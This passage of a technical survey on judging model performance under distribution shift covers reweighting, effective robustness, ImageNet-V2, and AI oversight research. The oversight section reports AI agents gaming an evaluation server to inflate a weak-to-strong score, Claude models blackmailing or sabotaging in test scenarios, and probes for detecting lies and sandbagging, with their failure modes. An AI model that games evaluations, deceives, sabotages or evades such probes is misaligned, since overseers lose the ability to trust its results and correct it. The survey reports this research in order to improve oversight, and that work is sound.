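with pairs of equal risk counting half in the numerator. The calculation requires no training on the new patients and no knowledge of who fell ill.

Suppose half the patients in the original hospital have a risk of 10 percent and half a risk of 50 percent. A correct model has a c-statistic of 0.74. In the new hospital, the risks are 25 and 35 percent. The average risk is still 30 percent, but a correct model has a c-statistic of only 0.56. The model-based value is also 0.56, so the whole drop of 0.18 is due to the patient mix.

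The benchmark's weakness is that it relies on the predictions it is meant to check. Suppose the model still predicts risks of 10 and 50 percent for two groups of patients in the new hospital, although the true risks are 25 and 35 percent because the symptom it uses is less informative there. The model-based value is then 0.74 and the observed one 0.56. This gap suggests a poorly fitted model, but refitting would correct only the predicted risks and leave the observed value at 0.56, because the model already ranks the patients correctly. The new hospital is harder for any model with these inputs, which only the refitted value shows.

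Refitting has its own bias if researchers score the new model on the patients they fitted it to. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* compares risk models across many populations. In each population, the model fitted there scored at least as well as any model from elsewhere. These best scores ranged from below 0.60 to about 0.80, which suggests that populations differ greatly in difficulty. However, each best score comes from the data used to fit the model, so overfitting may account for part of the model's lead.

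### Estimating a score without labels

Reweighting can also remove the need for test-domain labels. Researchers weight the labelled training-domain examples so that their inputs resemble the test domain's, and score the model on the weighted examples. This estimates the OOD score, not the reference score. Comparing it with the unweighted score indicates how large a drop to expect from the change in inputs alone.

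Estimating how much more common each input is in the test domain is difficult when there are many features. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid it for data in tables. They choose a set of statistics Φ(*x*), such as which of ten ranges each feature falls in, and require the weighted training-domain averages of these statistics to equal the test-domain averages. Of all the weights that satisfy this, they choose the most even ones, which have the form

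$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j))}$$

where the vector ξ is set to make the averages match. They report estimates 30 to 70 percent better than those of earlier methods.

The estimate depends on which statistics are matched. In an example from Amoukou and colleagues, the weighted training inputs are −1 and 1 in equal numbers, the test inputs are −2 and 2 in equal numbers, and the only statistic is the mean, so the statistics match although the inputs differ. Suppose the correct label is positive for every input above zero, but the model predicts positive only above 1.5. It gets half of the training inputs wrong and all of the test inputs right, so the estimated error rate would be 50 percent and the true one zero. Even with good statistics, the estimate is reliable only if some model can do well in both domains, as in Ben-David and colleagues'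 theorem.

Weights also cannot correct for a variable that nobody recorded. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that texts from two domains may differ in who wrote or labelled them, or in details that a model's numerical representation of the text discards. The estimated performance may then be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues bound the possible error in the estimated loss by

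$$\rho \, C_Y \, C_D \, \sigma \, \nu$$

Here σ measures how much of the variation in loss the observed variables fail to predict, and ν measures how uneven the weights are. Researchers can estimate both from the data. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ measure how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss and change the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two effects coincide. Researchers must assume values for these three, but they can use the influence of observed variables as a guide. With σ = 0.4, ν = 1.5, ρ = 1 and both *C* values at 0.3, the bound is 0.054, so the true error rate could be about 25 percent when the estimate is 20 percent.

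The same change in inputs can also have causes that call for opposite corrections. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. If recorded listening falls, users may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a data processing fault may have replaced some users' activity with zeros, while their behaviour hasn't changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score using either reweighting or optimal transport, which matches each new record to a labelled old one and assumes that the label has stayed the same.

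| What changed | Error if one assumes no change in score | Error with reweighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gives an almost exact estimate when users' behaviour really changes, but a worse one than assuming no change when the data are faulty. When both occur, assuming no change gives the best estimate of the three. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults as they happen, reproducing them in the labelled data and reweighting only for the change in behaviour. This generally improved the estimates, but it requires knowing what went wrong. Some faults can go unnoticed, such as the duplicate-removal step that distorted the contest data in Schreiber and colleagues' study.

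For images, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing labels with a combination of the model's own predictions and those of a general-purpose image model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions on the web. The more confident model gets more weight. The method estimates the error rate from how far the model agrees with the combined predictions. Across 18 datasets, the estimate was off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next best method. Many of the gaps a researcher would want to measure are no larger than this.

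### Judging a model against other models

Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses other models to account for difficulty. It builds on the "accuracy on the line" pattern, which is usually clearest after the transformation logit(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on a wider range of shifts in 2021. For a model *f*, the effective robustness is

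$$\text{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f) - \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)) + b\big)$$

where expit reverses the logit, and *w* and *b* come from fitting the line to a set of baseline models. The method requires labelled test data and dozens of models, but no training on the test domain. A test set that is harder for every model lowers the whole line, so it does not count against any one of them.

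*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* fits a line directly to accuracy percentages, predicting ImageNet-V2 accuracy as 1.11 times the original ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2. ResNet-152 scored 78.3 percent on the original images and 67.0 percent on the new ones, a drop of 11.3 points. The line predicts 66.7 percent, so the network's effective robustness is close to zero.

Zero means that the model is no more robust than the baseline models. If the shift cost every model 10 points, the line would absorb the loss, just as it absorbs difficulty. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, who built ImageNet-V2, offer a simple model of such lines that makes this clear, though they don't claim that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill *s*. Its accuracy is then

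$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let σ be 1 and let μ rise from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with a skill of 1.2 falls from 80 to 69 percent, and one with a skill of 2 falls from 92 to 86, so the better model loses less. But accuracy depends only on the difference *s* − μ. Scores would fall by the same amounts if the images were no harder and the shift had reduced every classifier's skill by 0.5.

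The result also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution (ID). *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test set was held-out YFCC images.

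A model tends to score lower on an ID test set that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a low OOD score, which the model easily exceeds. This matters for models pretrained on web data because earlier studies measured their robustness using ImageNet alone. Shi and colleagues instead predict OOD accuracy from a model's accuracy on both ID test sets, which turns the line into a plane. The table shows average effective robustness over four shifted test sets, in percentage points. LAION is another collection of captioned web images.

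| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Both ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | trained on ImageNet | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | trained on ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet and LAION | trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |

These models were also used to fit the plane, so values near zero are partly a result of the fit. The models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit are better evidence. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, but it was still 7.5 points on one of the four test sets.

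Shi and colleagues conclude that these web-trained models have no real advantage in effective robustness, but that conclusion depends on what a study holds constant. A high score on LAION images also indicates that a model was trained on LAION. If the variety of web images helps a model to recognise drawings, the accuracy predicted from the plane already includes that benefit, so effective robustness is still near zero even though the model is no less useful for classifying drawings.

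The two-test-set version also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out most of today's leading commercial models. Shi and colleagues point out that a test set meant to be shifted may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web. Under some shifts, accuracy on the two test sets has no linear relationship, or a negative one, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

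### Matched images and human accuracy

Another approach is to build a new test set that is as hard as the old one. Recht and colleagues tried this with ImageNet-V2. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the source of the original images, and had at least ten crowd workers judge each one. They made three test sets from this pool. In the same experiment, the original images had an average selection frequency (the share of workers who selected an image) of 0.71.

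| How they chose the images in each class | Selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the ten that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 |
| ten with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| ten that match the original distribution of frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |

The researchers had also removed mislabelled images by hand, so choosing different correctly labelled photographs was enough to change accuracy by 14 points. ImageNet-V2 usually refers to the matched version. Recht and colleagues also trained models on part of the new test set, but the results could not explain the drop. However, the new set is less than 1 percent of the size of ImageNet, so a model could have learned little from it.

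Engstrom and colleagues, who traced much of this drop to noise in the votes, use a simplified model to show how the mismatch depends on the number of workers. In it, the frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original test set and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a lower average, in the new pool. Matching on the votes of *n* workers then produces a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{pool}}$$

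With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 29 percent of the matched set has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9 percent. The pattern was similar in the real data, where the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new set slightly ahead. Weighting the new images to match the original frequencies removed about half of the accuracy drop, leaving 5.7 points. One correction for the remaining noise in the votes reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a second gave their final estimate of 3.6. They suspect that differences between individual workers, which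 they did not model, explain some of the rest.

These corrections treat images that workers select less often as harder, but those images may not be harder for people who know the task. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had them label 1,000 images from each test set. The study counted any valid label for an image as correct, for both people and models.

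| | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Average of the five people | 95.2 | 94.6 | 0.6 |

People lost only about half a point, and their high starting accuracy does not explain why they lost so much less than ResNet-50. In the model of skill and difficulty, an increase in difficulty large enough to take ResNet-50 from 84.2 to 75.7 percent would take people from 95.2 to about 91 percent, a loss of about 4 points.

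The results of Engstrom and colleagues and of Shankar and colleagues are compatible. Models are less accurate on images that crowd workers hesitate over, but trained people can still identify those images. Most of the models' accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 is therefore a failure of the models, judged against human accuracy. This does not show that training on more images like those in ImageNet-V2 would have fixed the drop, which is what a test-to-test comparison would measure.

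Human accuracy is an imperfect reference for other reasons too. The five labellers had co-written the study, and three of them had reviewed the test images at least six months earlier. The other two still lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points between the two test sets. People and models also find different things hard. The labellers made more mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds, but on inanimate objects the best labeller exceeded 99 percent on both test sets, while the best network scored 95 and 89. There is no human reference for tasks that people cannot do by eye, such as predicting where a protein binds to DNA.

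## How does research on AI oversight use target-trained references?

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this will stop working for models much more capable than their raters. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, nobody can reliably judge whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run.

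*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two possible solutions. Researchers could split a hard task into parts that people can check, or train the model on related tasks that are easy to check and hope that the skill carries over. The second solution relies on robustness to distribution shift, with easy tasks as the training domain and hard tasks as the test domain.

The train-to-train gap is not very informative here, because hard tasks lower any model's score. Researchers therefore compare the model with one trained on the hard tasks. Training that second model requires correct answers, so they use stand-in tasks with known answers, such as college exam questions.

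### The gap as a fraction

Studies of this kind usually report a ratio instead of a drop in points. An older version comes from work on sentiment in Amazon reviews, where each product category is a domain. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) follows Glorot and colleagues, who had used it in 2011. Let *e*(S, T) be the error rate of a classifier trained on the source and tested on the target, and $e_b(T,T)$ the error rate of a baseline classifier trained and tested on the target. Then

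$$\text{transfer loss} = e(S,T) - e_b(T,T), \qquad \text{transfer ratio} = \frac{e(S,T)}{e_b(T,T)}$$

The transfer loss is the test-to-test gap measured in errors. The ratio depends heavily on how easy the target is. An error rate of 4 percent against a reference of 2 percent gives a ratio of 2, while 22 percent against 20 percent gives 1.1, although the loss is 2 points in both cases. The reference always comes from the same baseline method, so a new method can't improve its ratio by doing worse on the target domain, as happened with one of the MRI networks.

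Oversight research uses a different ratio, which also includes a lower reference point. Burns and colleagues call theirs the performance gap recovered (PGR). Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, call theirs the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}, \qquad \text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

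All the scores come from the same test data. In the SGR, "easy" and "hard" are the scores of models trained on easy and on hard examples, and "unsupervised" is the score of the same model without any training on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the model does as well as the target-trained reference, and 0 means that it does no better than the lower reference point. Subtracting the SGR from 1 gives

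$$1 - \text{SGR} = \frac{\text{hard} - \text{easy}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

The numerator is the test-to-test gap, and the denominator is the gain from training on the hard domain.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a small language model stands in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels and then used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The strong ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. The student and the ceiling train on the same kind of inputs, so the shift is in the labels.

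The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50 percent, but on chatbot preferences it was usually about 10 percent. Adding a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student.

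A higher PGR does not mean a better model. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise two newer networks.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR | Gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8% | 3.0 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5% | 10.7 |

ViT-B/8 is 3.5 points more accurate, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. Burns and colleagues wanted to know how much of a network's potential the weak labels brought out, which the PGR measures, but someone choosing a classifier would look at accuracy.

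The ceiling also depends on the training method. On a subset of the language tasks, average accuracy was 82 percent after fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels, and 72 percent after training only a linear classifier on the model's internal features. The ceiling therefore measures only what one training method extracts, although Burns and colleagues describe it as intuitively "everything the strong model knows".

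Hase and colleagues object to using the weak model as the lower reference point, because a large model may beat a small trained one without any training on the task. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the untrained large model 75, the student 72 and the ceiling 80. The PGR is 12/20, or 60 percent, even though training on the weak labels made the large model worse. With the untrained model as the lower reference point, the ratio is −3/5, or −60 percent. This happened in some of Burns and colleagues' chess results, where students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

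### Easy training data and hard tests

Hase and colleagues took questions from school science, college-level science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems, and divided them into easy and hard by human measures such as grade level or the number of reasoning steps. They gave Llama-2-70b, an open language model, up to ten solved examples in its prompt, either all easy or all hard, and tested it on hard questions. The SGR was between about 70 and 100 percent, and they concluded that supervising models on hard tasks may be easier than previously thought.

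Their confidence intervals are much less reassuring than the estimates.

| Dataset | Measure of hardness | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grade level | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC | expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| ARC | cognitive skill required | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | high school or college | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | reasoning steps | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
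| GSM8k (word problems) | reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

Only two of the six intervals lie entirely above 0.70. The StrategyQA data are consistent both with easy examples being useless and with them being much better than hard ones.

Small denominators are one cause of these wide intervals. If the three scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the standard error of a ratio *R* is approximately

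$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1 + R^2 + (1-R)^2}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

Suppose σ is 2 points and *R* is 0.75. If training on hard data improves the score by 20 points, the standard error is 0.13. If it improves the score by only 4 points, the standard error is 0.64, so the ratio is almost uninformative, and the formula itself becomes unreliable. Gains this small do occur. When Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b on MMLU questions of all levels, it scored 48.3 percent without training, 56.8 with ten solved examples, and 52.8 after fine-tuning on 160 examples. The denominator would be 8.5 points with the solved examples and 4.5 with fine-tuning.

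### A ratio that rises because the reference gets worse

Label noise in the hard training data can raise the ratio even if the model under test stays the same. Suppose an untrained model scores 50 on the hard test, a model trained on easy data scores 57, and a model trained on correctly labelled hard data scores 60. The ratio is 7/10, or 70 percent. Now suppose annotators make mistakes on the hard training examples:

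| Hard training labels | Unsupervised | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR | Test-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 50 | 57 | 60 | 70% | 3 |
| some errors | 50 | 57 | 57 | 100% | 0 |
| more errors | 50 | 57 | 56 | 117% | −1 |

Easy-to-hard transfer appears to become perfect and then better than perfect, even though only the reference has changed. This is how low training value affects the test-to-test gap, expressed as a fraction.

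Oversight research is especially exposed to this problem because its hard tasks are by definition the ones that people label badly. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer about 90 percent of MMLU questions correctly, and at most 72 percent of the hardest graduate-level science questions. They also added errors to the MMLU labels, at twice the rate for hard examples as for easy ones. Once the rates reached 10 percent for easy examples and 20 percent for hard ones, training on easy data gave a better score on hard questions than training on hard data. That is a good reason to collect easy data, but it doesn't show that the model transfers better.

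Random errors in the test labels do less harm to a ratio than to a gap. They shrink the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, but its standard error grows because the denominator is smaller.

The PGR depends on the kind of mistakes in the weak labels as well as their number. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, its mistakes became trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent, although the weak labels were as accurate as before. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at predicting human judgements, including the wrong ones, so their main results may be too optimistic.

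### Where the results stand

Later studies of easy-to-hard transfer disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Sun and colleagues that training only on easy tasks can beat training on all of them, and a 2025 finding by Pikus and colleagues that the hardest examples work best. Even the 2023 study by Burns and colleagues has a negative result, in which models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on the average puzzle but did about as well as the untrained model, or slightly worse, on hard puzzles.

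Kordi and colleagues suspect that human judgements of difficulty are part of the problem. They used the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset to estimate the difficulty β of each question and the ability θ of each model, with

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

This resembles the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues applied to ImageNet. The difficulty estimates correlated weakly with most human measures, such as grade level. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins of rising difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring bins and less on distant ones, and it sometimes made a model worse.

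Their main charts show the improvement over the untrained model and leave out the cells where the training and test bins are the same. That improvement is only the numerator of the SGR. A model trained on easy questions may gain little on the hardest bin because it transfers badly, or because no training set of that size would help. The hardest bins probably also have the most wrong labels, since Guo found that selecting images that models get wrong also selects mislabelled ones. Telling these cases apart would require splitting each bin and training a reference model on one half, but the bins are small. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin.

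The PGR has become a standard measure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses it along with Burns and colleagues' three training steps. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents built on its Claude models try to raise the PGR. Anthropic reports in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with two small open models. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

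The agents had nearly closed the gap to the target-trained reference, at least on the models and data they worked with. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. The agents had access to an evaluation server, and scoring a method repeatedly can fit it to one test. Anthropic writes that the agents gamed the measure in ways the company had not anticipated, and that the main difficulty is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. To guard against this problem, Burns and colleagues had developed their methods without using about half of their language tasks or their largest model.

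### Lie detectors

People might also be able to oversee a model by looking inside it. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, and predicts something about the text, such as whether it is a lie. Researchers can train probes on known lies, but want to use them to detect lies they don't already know about.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four language models that had been told to deceive, then tested the probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful intention. With the most data and full access to the activations, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the new kinds. More training data usually made transfer slightly worse, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

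This is a train-to-train gap, because no probe was trained on the new kinds of lie. Some of these lies may leave a weaker trace in the activations, in which case a probe trained on them would do badly too. In one setting, where models under pressure choose a different answer from their usual one, AUC fell almost to chance. We can't tell from the scores whether the probes had learned the wrong signal or there was little signal to detect.

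Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a reference on target data in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their source data were role-playing scenarios, and their targets were two insider trading tests and one sandbagging test, where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming.

| Target | AUC of source-trained probe | AUC of target-trained probe | Test-to-test gap |
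|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.230 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.076 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.263 |

The signal is present in all three targets, so most of the failure on sandbagging comes from the shift. To find a better source-trained probe, Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and used target labels to pick 8 to 15 components on average. A probe that used these components but was trained only on source data scored 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. A good probe could therefore be trained on the source data, but ordinary training did not find it.

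Their practical method uses no target labels. A language model describes each component and rates how well it should generalise, and the probe uses the best-rated ones. The AUC rose to 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78 and 25 percent of the gap to the probe with hand-picked components, respectively. Yoo and Skapars call the confirmation test uninformative because there was so little room for improvement. The gap to the target-trained probe was only 0.076, so a change of 0.02 in AUC would move the ratio by 26 percentage points.

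*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared more domains, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In every domain, probes trained on that domain scored above 0.95 on it. In-domain scores therefore differ by less than 0.05 between any two domains, so the train-to-train and test-to-test gaps must nearly agree. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. The shift accounts for almost all of the loss on both kinds.

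A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probes. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, the domains do not conflict, because one probe works on all of them. The probe might detect which dataset an example comes from and use a signal specific to that dataset, but Ying and colleagues also extracted single directions that separate true from false in every domain.

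Another way to compare two probes is to measure the angle between their weight vectors. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions, and that transfer succeeds only between aligned ones. Ying and colleagues reply that most directions in activation space hardly vary, so the plain angle is misleading. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test data with covariance Σ, they use

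$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

which predicts the AUC after transfer almost perfectly (*R²* = 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain angle). The formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. One of them is the target-trained probe, whose outputs follow the correct labels closely, so a high correlation with it nearly guarantees a high AUC. The measure explains transfer well, but it can't replace target labels.

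In-domain scores are a poor guide even for choosing which layer to probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same statements with a "not" added. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on the negated versions was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes from the middle layers transferred well.

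### Training on cases like the test

A target-trained model can also do well on the target without having learned what the target was meant to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic used fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of the tests.

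Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test in which the assistant behaves well, and the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the responses also explained the ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

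They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These differ far more from the test, because the assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. The model did as well on the test with 3 million tokens (units of text) of this data as with the largest set of similar scenarios, which had 85 million. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audits.

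If researchers used the model trained on similar scenarios as the reference, the model trained on advice would recover about 100 percent of the gap, and the two would look equivalent. Their difference appears only in situations unlike either training set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

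## How should a benchmark be built to separate shift from domain differences?

Benchmark designers can separate the performance drop caused by a shift from differences between domains only if they plan for it while collecting data. The WILDS datasets had too little labelled test-domain data for a fair test-to-test comparison afterwards. Planning for one takes six steps, each with a drawback.

### 1. Label enough data in every domain

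Every domain should be able to serve as both source and target, so each needs a training set and a separate test set. Suppose a benchmark includes eight hospitals, and a full set of labels for one hospital covers 1,600 training images and 400 test images. The usual design trains on six hospitals and uses the other two only for testing, which takes 12,800 labels. Full sets for all eight take 16,000, or 25 percent more.

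The same annotators should label examples from all the domains in random order. If each hospital's pathologists label only their own slides, nobody can separate differences between hospitals from differences between pathologists. Sharing annotators can be the hardest part to arrange, because the images have to leave the hospital.

### 2. Train on each domain and test on all of them

Testing a trained model takes little compute, so with eight hospitals, one model per hospital can be tested on all eight, giving a table of 64 scores. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores and the other 56 cells hold the OOD scores. Publishing the whole table lets readers calculate both gaps in both directions, and the symmetric estimate, for any pair of hospitals.

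Biostatisticians call this cross-study validation. Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, applied it to eight collections of gene activity measurements from breast tumours. They predicted how long patients survive without the cancer spreading. They calculated the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, for every pairing of training and validation collection. Ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of one collection, inflated the scores of every algorithm they tried. It also ranked the algorithms differently, so the best algorithm within a collection may not be the best for a new one.

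In-domain scores may not indicate which domains a model will perform poorly on. *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error*, which covers gene activity in lung tissue, reports no significant correlation between performance in ordinary cross-validation and performance on studies left out of training.

The average over a table means little if a few domains behave very differently from the rest. *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) therefore groups the studies while comparing the algorithms, to find a subset within which the comparison is reliable. Designers should fix the grouping rule in advance, because otherwise they may discard the domains where the shift hurts performance most.

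Few people would deploy a model trained on one hospital if they had data from seven, so the table should also include models trained on all domains but one. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) uses this design to compare 28 training methods on recognising dividing cells. It tests on each of five domains in turn, using three random choices of settings and three runs of each, for a total of 45 training runs per method.

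### 3. Match the training sets in size

Models trained on a domain with little data are weak, so they score lower both on other domains and on their own. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* publishes a full table of train-test results for five collections of drug tests on cancer cells, but the largest has 286,665 measurements and the smallest has 4,941. If a model trained on the smallest collection does badly on the others, the shift and the shortage of data are equally plausible causes.

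Cutting every training set to the size of the smallest solves this but discards more than 98 percent of the largest collection. A designer can publish one table with equal training sets, to measure the shift, and another with all the data, to show the performance users would get. Training at two or three sizes in between shows whether the reference models are still improving with more data. If they are, the test-to-test gap is probably too small. Each extra size requires a full round of training.

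### 4. Report both gaps and a mixed reference

The drug response benchmark makes a train-to-train comparison by dividing each model's OOD score by its score on the collection it was trained on. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own collection and 0.40 on a second one, and a model trained on the second collection scores 0.44 there. The benchmark's ratio is 0.50, but dividing by the second model's score gives 0.91. A benchmark should report both ratios along with the scores.

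A mixed reference, trained on data from both domains, checks whether one model can serve both. If it scores far below the locally trained model, the domains may conflict, as seems to happen with JUND binding in some cell types. The mixed training set should be the same total size as the others, and the benchmark should publish the mixing proportions.

Organisers who worry that competitors will train on the labelled target data can train the reference models themselves and release only the scores. With eight domains, training one mixed reference model for each adds eight training runs, plus a separate search for good settings.

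### 5. Estimate each domain's noise ceiling

A second group of annotators should relabel a random sample of each domain's test examples. The sample has to be random because examples that models get wrong are more likely than average to be mislabeled.

If two annotators each mislabel a fraction *e* of yes-or-no examples, independently of each other, they disagree on

$$2e(1-e)$$

of them. Disagreement on 18 percent of examples therefore implies an error rate of 10 percent and a noise ceiling of 90 percent. With 200 relabelled examples, the error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 7 to 13 percent. Mistakes that both annotators share stay hidden. For numerical labels, the correlation between two repeated measurements estimates their reliability, and its square root is the ceiling on a model's correlation. A repeat correlation of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.90. In the example with eight hospitals,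 relabelling 200 images in each adds 1,600 labels, or 10 percent.

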